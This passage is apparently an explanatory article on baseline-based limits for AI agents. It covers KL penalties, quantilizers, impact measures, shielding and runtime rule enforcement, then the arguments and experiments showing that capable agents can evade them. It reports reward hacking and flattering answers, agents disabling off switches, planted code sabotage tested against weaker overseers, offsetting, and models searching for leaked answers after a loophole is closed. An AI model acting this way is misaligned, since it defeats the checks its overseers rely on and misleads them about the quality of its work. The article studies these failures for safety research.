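| Impact test | Compares the price with the price under reference levels | Relative reachability; attainable utility preservation |
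| Replacement | Overwrites the offer | Shielding; runtime rule enforcement |

The analogy breaks down in one important way because grid operators don't change a firm's goal, whereas reference-policy penalties and impact measures add a term to the agent's objective. These methods therefore work more like a tax on departures from the baseline than like a screen. Quantilizers, shielding and runtime rules leave the objective unchanged and limit how the agent may pursue it.

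### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Because the predicted reward is imperfect, the policy may learn to produce responses that score well but that people would dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking.

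To limit reward hacking, developers penalize distance from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training:

objective = E[reward] − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here E[reward] is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(policy, reference) = sum over responses of policy probability × log(policy probability / reference probability)

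It is zero when the two policies match, and large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference would rarely give. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best policy under this objective is the reference tilted toward high rewards. Each response's probability is proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model can give either a sound answer, which earns a reward of 1, or a flattering one, which earns 3 because of an error in the reward. The reference policy gives the flattering answer 1% of the time.

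| Penalty weight β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 3% |

The reference policy corresponds to the reference level and β to the margin, with a higher β meaning a tighter limit. The penalty grows smoothly, unlike the treatment of offers in New England, which changes suddenly between $60 and $61. It also applies to every departure, harmful or not, so an unusually good answer is penalized as much as an equally unusual bad one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty is widely used and significantly reduces reward hacking, but also restricts how much the policy can improve. Its own method limits departures in a compressed representation of the responses, which leaves the policy more freedom.

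A reference policy can also drift, much like reference creep. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates that k rounds of this with weight β should lead to the same policy as one round with weight β/k. In the example, rounds with a β of 1 would raise the share of flattering answers to 7%, then 36%, 80% and 97%, even though the penalty is the same in each round.

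The experiments in that paper turned out better than this arithmetic suggests. The predicted reward rose about as expected, but the true reward, which stands for what the designers want, was significantly higher with resets than with a single stage of training. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes. A developer can also check the result before resetting the reference, whereas a power seller raises its own reference level for profit.

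*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalizes distance from both the original reference and the current policy, with a share α of the penalty on the original. If the reward stays fixed and each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy drifts only to the point where a single penalty of weight α × β on the original reference would put it. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, flattering answers would level off at 36%. The original reference limits drift the way a power seller's offers at cost do, by repeatedly bringing its average back down.

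### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference, but a high enough reward can still make a rare action common. Quantilizers, an older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cap how much more likely any action can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. Designers start with a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q.

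The cap, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states it, is

quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ trusted probability of that action / q

If an action can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose q = 0.01 and the trusted distribution consists of 100,000 equally likely trading plans. One would crash the market and cost $10 million, and the rest are harmless. A person choosing among them at random has an expected cost of $100. The quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 plans with the highest expected profit. If the crash plan is among them, the quantilizer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, so its expected cost is $10,000, or 100 times the person's. If the crash plan ranks lower, the quantilizer never picks it. A maximizer that ranked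 the crash plan first would always choose it and cause the full $10 million loss.

This works without anyone identifying the crash plan. But if 1,000 of the 100,000 plans were equally harmful, they could fill the entire top 1%, in which case the quantilizer would be certain to pick one. The bound would still hold, because a person's expected cost would already be $100,000, but it would no longer offer any protection.

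A smaller q also makes the guarantee weaker. Carey's version for hidden costs is

expected true performance ≥ average score of the top fraction q − k/q

where k is the average hidden cost of the human demonstrations. Suppose k is 0.1, the top 10% of demonstrations score 8 on average, and the top 1% score 12. Choosing from the top 10% guarantees 8 − 1 = 7, while choosing from the top 1% guarantees only 12 − 10 = 2. If the score can instead underestimate true performance, Carey shows that either copying the demonstrations or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee.

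Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, but the real aim was to keep moving without falling. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the score did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with copying human play, the results were mixed. Choosing from the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better for the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car between two hills and at video pinball, which was the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

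MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that a quantilizer can make an action up to 1/q times more likely than a person would, and this factor multiplies with each step. Suppose a harmful plan takes three unusual steps, each of which a person would take one time in a thousand. A person would complete the plan one time in a billion. With q = 0.01, an agent that quantilizes each step separately could take each step one time in ten, and so could complete the plan one time in a thousand.

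*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers are unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning uniformly and so lose a lot of performance. New England's screen avoids much of this loss by limiting only sellers that appear to have market power.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Grid operators can use offers from hours with strong competition. For an AI agent, the natural source is records of human behavior, which are plentiful for booking flights but do not exist for tasks no person can do.

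### Choosing a baseline for effects

Limits on conduct can penalize an odd but harmless action and miss a familiar one that does damage. An impact measure instead penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its baseline would. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

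where d measures how different the two states are. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room would walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. The same agent would still break eggs to make an omelette, because there the reward depends on it.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes for other reasons, and an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state has an incentive to stop those changes too. Researchers built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. An agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. An operator that compared today's power price with yesterday's would make a similar mistake by blaming a seller for an increase caused by more expensive gas.

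The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It solves the sushi problem but creates another, which the researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. The agent can collect its reward and then end the departure by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

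The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. An operator's impact test is most like this baseline, because the software re-clears one auction at a time and takes the current state of the grid as given. Looking only at the next moment would miss delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it three steps later. The researchers therefore project what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case.

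Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, compared with that outcome, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task. A power plant that does nothing is withholding its capacity, so grid operators compare its offer with a competitive offer instead of with no offer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the baseline.

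Stepwise inaction is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

### Relative reachability

An impact measure also needs a definition of distance. An obvious definition, how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, treats every irreversible change alike, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

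Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. With three vases, each whole or broken, the world has eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 4/8. Breaking all three leaves one, so the penalty is 7/8.

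They compared the baselines in three tiny simulated worlds. The table gives the results for a version of relative reachability in which states that take longer to reach count for less.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Does not jam a box in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

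Measuring only how hard it is to return to the baseline failed the box test with all three baselines. The results show that a poor baseline can itself cause harm, but they are weak evidence that a good one would work elsewhere. The researchers tuned β separately for each world and gave the agent a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. They also say that the exact calculation is impractical in more complex worlds because it covers every pair of states.

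### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is defined in terms of goals rather than states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will misspecify an agent's reward and correct it later. Correcting the reward doesn't help if the agent has already broken the factory's equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue other goals, since one of them may be the right one.

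Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Q_i(action) is the most the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking the action. The agent then maximizes

reward − λ × (sum of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|) / (sum of Q_i(nothing))

Suppose the agent could still score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would lower one of those scores to 4, while pushing it aside would lower it only to 9. With λ at 0.67, the penalties are 0.67 × 6/20 = 0.20 and 0.67 × 1/20 = 0.03. If both routes lead to a reward of 1, the agent pushes the crate aside.

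The three researchers tested AUP in five small grid worlds. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Method | Crate stays out of corner | Person unharmed | Off switch left alone | Rescued vase kept | Delivery to a person not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
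| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is with an early form of relative reachability that used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices, and Krakovna and colleagues later adopted a form of the stepwise baseline.

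The off switch shows why AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Their results conflict with the AUP results for the starting-state baseline, under which all their agents left the switch alone.

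The researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random. The standard setup used 30, but five were enough to avoid the side effects, even though none of the goals described them. This result is the best support for the claim that designers can limit harm without spelling out human values. The proposed explanation is that goals overlap, so damage that interferes with one tends to interfere with many. But random goals may represent human interests much less well outside a grid world with a handful of objects.

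The strength of the penalty, λ, matters as much as an operator's margin does. When λ was too small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner, and when it was above 1, the agent never went to its goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

### A version for language model agents

AUP required the agent to learn how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal, and designers had to choose λ by hand. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted it to language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the agent is considering and also score a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the sum of the differences, and the system picks the action with the highest

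usefulness − λ × sum of |overseer's score for the action − its score for the baseline|

After each choice, λ changes according to whether the action did harm:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.3, and harm is either 0 or 1. One harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm approaches 1 in 20.

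Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. Ten overseers, each a weaker model that saw the patch and four random files, scored the patches. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the paper's figures, of how many problems a system with no overseers would have solved at the same rate of flaws by choosing at random between the lowest-effort and highest-effort patches.

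| Target | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lowest-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the overseers raised the share of problems solved by only about one percentage point or less (one to four problems out of 300). Most of the safety came from falling back on the baseline more often, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether weak models can recognize a strong model's sabotage.

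The second test, on a text adventure game with ethical choices, is more encouraging. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% while the score stayed about the same (55.5, compared with 54.0 without a limit). Randomly switching between the unlimited agent and the most ethical option would have scored roughly 46.

The system also has to find out after each action whether that action did harm. The researchers knew where they had planted flaws, but a company using such an agent might not discover a flaw for months. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it adjusts only after harm occurs.

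### Judging conduct before consequences

New England's operator tests impact only for offers that have failed the conduct test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses almost the same order to score what AI agents did. The auditor first rates how far the agent went beyond what the user authorized (its mandate). An agent that fixes the requested bug and suggests a related cleanup gets the lowest score, 1. The auditor then rates the consequences of only those actions that fell outside the mandate. Changes to shared but unimportant systems score 5, and irreversible effects outside the organization score 9.

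An agent that stayed within its mandate automatically gets a consequence score of 1, however much its actions changed. Grid operators likewise accept a very high price if the offer behind it is close to the seller's reference level. The two scores are separate, whereas a grid operator intervenes only when an offer exceeds both margins. The audit also happens after the agent has acted, so it prevents nothing by itself.

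### Blocking and replacing actions

Shielding checks each action an agent proposes against a safety rule, then allows it, blocks it or substitutes a safe one. A shield has to act while a safe option still exists, so its designers work backwards from the states they want to avoid. For example, a car moving at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so its shield must start braking at least 40 meters from an obstacle. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this kind of veto with AUP, which uses an added reward to protect the agent's own options.

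Runtime rule enforcement applies the idea to language model agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, make it reconsider, or carry out a preset action instead. Carrying out a preset action is the closest of these responses to replacing an offer with its reference level.

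Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, which covered ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. For an agent that wrote and ran code in response to risky requests, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs. The share flagged rises to 91% when two categories are excluded because their programs did not contain the requested flaw. On inspection, 58 of the 333 flagged programs (17%) were harmless.

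The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks used in the tests, so the results show that rules can stop known risks. Rules written by a language model caught 87% of the risky code but kept the self-driving system within the law in only five of the eight scenarios.

Some rules concern the order of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an account. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, translate such rules into logic and check every proposed action against the record of earlier ones. If an action would break a rule, the software makes the model generate another action. They tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

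| Model and setting | Followed the rules, without and with enforcement | Completed the task within the rules, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

When users tried to trick the shop's agent into harmful actions, such as sending a refund to the wrong account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 29.4% of the time without enforcement and never with it. But checking made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, take 44% longer per task. The 100% figures also cover only written rules.

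*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows how uneven individual rules can be. In the study, an airline agent's software carried out any properly formatted request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no error message appeared. Four simple checks on proposed changes raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. In a single small experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%.

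Nearly all of the small model's gain came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. That check blocked 161 requests and was right every time, while another was right only 5% of the time. A market operator with a bad reference level would also intervene wrongly, and could not detect this from the total number of interventions. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden requests.

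None of these checks has a general impact test, although a rule's condition can include one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two further guards. Progent limits conduct by giving each action only the permissions it needs, and POLAR limits effects by blocking actions that are hard to reverse.

A blocked agent usually chooses its own substitute, whereas a grid operator imposes the reference level. Letting the agent choose keeps it useful, because it can look for a permitted way to finish the job, but it may also find another harmful route. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged this kind of monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on LLM agents. They found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rated the evidence for most of the field's main findings as very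 uncertain.

Dantas and colleagues think the main bottleneck is writing the rules. On one benchmark, language models translated only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions into formal ones with the right meaning. For the shop policy that Kamath and colleagues used, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as well as the researchers' own, but that policy was short and explicit, like a tariff. Someone would first have to decide what an instruction such as "do not harm the customer's interests" covers, which is the problem that comparison with a baseline was supposed to avoid.

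## The case that capable AI systems defeat such limits

Blocking or penalizing an action does not remove an agent's reason for choosing it. Critics of baseline methods argue that a capable agent will keep searching until it finds another action that serves the same goal and may do as much harm. Power companies similarly moved their markups into parts of an offer that the screen did not test. An AI agent may have far more options than a power company and may search them faster.

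### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the basic argument. If an agent ranks plan X first and its designers add a penalty that covers X, the agent's new top choice is likely to be a similar plan that falls just outside the penalty.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It eventually becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize the AI for drugging people by force, and it plans to pay humans to do the drugging. They block that, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. After the next patch, it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find another gap. By then the programmers may be unable to change its goal. Good behavior after a patch is weak evidence that the patch will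 last.

A list of bans can cover nearly every harmful plan and still fail to prevent harm. Suppose an agent can think of 1,000 harmful plans and the bans cover 990 of them. The bans would make an agent that chose plans at random much safer, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will still choose a harmful one if any of the ten unbanned plans outscores every harmless plan. If the agent later becomes able to think of 100,000 harmful plans and the bans still cover 99% of them, it will have 1,000 unbanned harmful plans to choose from.

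The argument assumes that the agent chooses plans by their results, that its setting is too complex for its designers to list every substitute for a blocked plan, and that the designers cannot state exactly what they want. Each assumption can fail. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who bans the center square can check that no other square works almost as well. An operator could test every part of a power offer because it has few parts, but those tests would not cover the seller's fuel purchases and trades in other markets, which are outside the offer. An agent that can browse the web and write code has even more options.

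Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep banning bad moves. Few everyday tasks have such a complete test of success.

Whether AI systems will choose plans by their results is more disputed. In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while penalizing a few bad methods looked "totally doomed", so he expected reasonable developers to build something else. The reply was that his alternative, an agent guided by human approval, would probably also end up maximizing something.

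Another response is to have the agent learn the rule behind the patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a blue vase after its owner forbids it to break white ones. From a few such bans, the robot might infer that it should not break vases at all. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, which favors the general ban. Another pointed out that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. For example, a robot whose owner rewards it by pressing a button may learn to value the button. A third cited Eurisko, an early AI program that several times found a close substitute for its old strategy after the rules of a naval wargame changed. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it.

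Arbital suggests allowing only approved kinds of plan instead of banning bad ones. The agent then can't use a new kind of plan until somebody approves it, which is safer but makes the agent less useful.

### Goodhart's law

Rewards and impact penalties are measures, and optimizing a measure can make it less informative. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

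*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which this can happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores overstate success | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches unusual cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal | Judging a drug by its effect at normal doses, then giving ten times as much |
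| Causal | Something else raises both the measure and the goal, so raising the measure alone achieves nothing | Making answers longer because informative answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | An agent manipulates the measure | A power seller raising its own reference level |

Adversarial over-optimization, in which a model manipulates its reward, should grow more than the other types as models become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how language models over-optimize a learned reward, but considered its own models too weak to manipulate it. The paper warned that its results might not hold for models that could do so.

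Even simple agents can over-optimize. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds on a reward that differed from the true one, and varied how hard the agents optimized it. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Early in training, the same changes tend to improve both rewards. Once the agent has made those changes, it may be able to raise the reward it is trained on only by sacrificing the true one. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real tasks.

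The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, then higher scores go with worse results among the highest scores.

### How a policy can score highly at a small divergence

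A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to a reference policy, where the reward is more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. A policy can then copy the reference almost all the time and very occasionally give a response whose reward is far too high. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high and its divergence from the reference close to zero, even though its responses are no better than the reference's.

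Suppose the probability that the reference policy gives a response with an error above t is 1/t² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. If a new policy raises that probability to 10/t, its average reward rises by about 20 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case, for any large t.

| t | Share of responses with an error above t | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
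|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

With a penalty weight β of 100 and t at 1,000, the policy in the heavy-tailed case gains 20 and incurs a penalty of about 8. At higher values of t, the penalty is almost zero. In the light-tailed case, the policy would gain 10 and incur a penalty of nearly 1,000, so the penalty works. In the earlier example of flattering answers, a β of only 2 was enough because the error was worth just a few points.

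Kwa and colleagues found the same failure when an agent accepts only responses that score above a very high threshold, so the failure is not specific to KL penalties. But they also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

Independence is a strong condition. Suppose a scorer rates very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

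The three researchers tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13. This is some evidence that the extreme failure did not affect those models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

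Other rewards may be riskier. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so the theorem could apply to an agent rewarded for trading profits. Capping its reward would avoid the problem, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identified a weakness that doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. Designers would like to keep an agent's behavior close to that of a person they trust, but they usually have only a model trained to imitate people. An agent can stay close to the model's behavior and still do things the person never would.

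Suppose a careful trader would never switch off the firm's risk alarm. A model trained on the trader's records cannot completely rule out that action, so it gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always switches off the alarm diverges from the model by only 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), but its divergence from the trader is infinite.

The formal result concerns an ideal imitator that predicts by weighing every computable pattern of behavior, with more weight on those with short descriptions. When something unprecedented happens, it cannot predict with certainty what the person would do, so it has to give some probability to many simple patterns. One of them is "act normally until this event, then maximize reward." An agent can therefore wait for such an event, use up some divergence from the imitator to switch to that pattern, and continue with it at little further divergence.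 The divergence needed to switch depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the reward and the event.

More training data barely helps, because the agent can keep waiting for a simple event that has not yet happened. As the data grow, the simplest such event becomes more complicated, but extremely slowly.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

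With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also stayed silent. The agent used much of its allowance at the start. After that, silence was the likely continuation, so staying silent used little more of it. With a limit of 10, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the conversations with Mixtral's own and rated Mixtral's better 85% of the time at a limit of 10 and 89% at a limit of 20.

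A divergence of 10 is roughly enough to turn something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. The researchers doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was smaller.

The result was bad but not catastrophic, and it supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple enough to exploit.

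### Offsetting and other ways to keep measured impact low

An impact penalty can cause harm through offsetting, as when an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to break. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulation, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, but an agent whose penalty used the inaction baseline and a common form of relative reachability scored 0.

Arbital's *Low impact* gives a more serious example, in which an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible does so, then causes enough other deaths to keep the world's death rate where it would have been. Designers could exempt the consequences of the cure from the penalty, but that would also exempt the consequences of a cure that spread out of control. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires the value judgments that an impact measure was meant to avoid.

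The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage as soon as it opens the door, and gives it no credit for closing the door.

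*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, instead of for the act of rescuing it. The agent would then have no reason to put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They consider the problem of offsetting unsolved.

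An agent can also exploit the baseline by arranging for the same outcome to occur without it. Suppose two agents share a task, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each has almost no impact when compared with what would happen if it did nothing, although together they may have a great deal. New England's grid operator avoids a similar error by simultaneously replacing all the offers that fail its conduct test. To do the same for AI agents, a designer would need to know which ones to test together, and an agent might build its own backup.

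Chaotic systems such as the weather create a different problem. Almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that could foresee these changes would count every action as having a large impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that a strong penalty on impact would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might not stop it from causing a hurricane. Better prediction makes the problem worse, even though an agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

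### How often models exploit flawed scoring

Recent experiments show that AI models exploit mistakes in their scoring, but at very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the related model DeepSeek-V3 cheated only 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero had additional reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference, but this compares only two models.

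The survey also warns against combining different kinds of exploitation into one rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this with tests on 21 games, where a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested most directly whether models keep searching after designers close a loophole. Eight models each tried 20 hard programming tasks three times. Gui had removed the known solutions and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still looked for the answer somewhere. When models found nothing in one place, they often tried others. Models searched for answers on all but two of the tasks, and they tended to search most often on the hardest ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, did not cheat.

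This fits the "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern, since the models moved from one source to another to get the same result. But Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, better training environments might prevent it, and Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a capable model need not behave this way. The barriers also held, since the answers the models looked for were not there.

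*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found much less cheating among 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks. Only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) included an attempt to exploit the scoring, and the highest rate for any model was 5.3%. The grading program ran separately from the agent and used its own clean copy of the checking code, so tampering never raised a score. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, but too little to change any model's rank.

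A less deliberate form of Goodhart's law was more common. The agents' work scored an average of 18 points higher (out of 100) on test cases they could see than on hidden ones. The gap was 12 points after excluding two tasks whose visible cases came from a different domain by design. The agents expected a gap of 5.5 points. In a follow-up test, telling them to check their work more carefully did not help, because they checked it against the same visible cases.

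The graders themselves are often unreliable. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. On average, the models preferred the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, but one model did so only 21% of the time for one kind of exploit. Larger models were not consistently better. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree. After Laguna's developers fixed the leaks they knew about, they found no significant cheating in their own models' runs.

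Recent models also appear to be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

### Better measures, shorter plans and temporary limits

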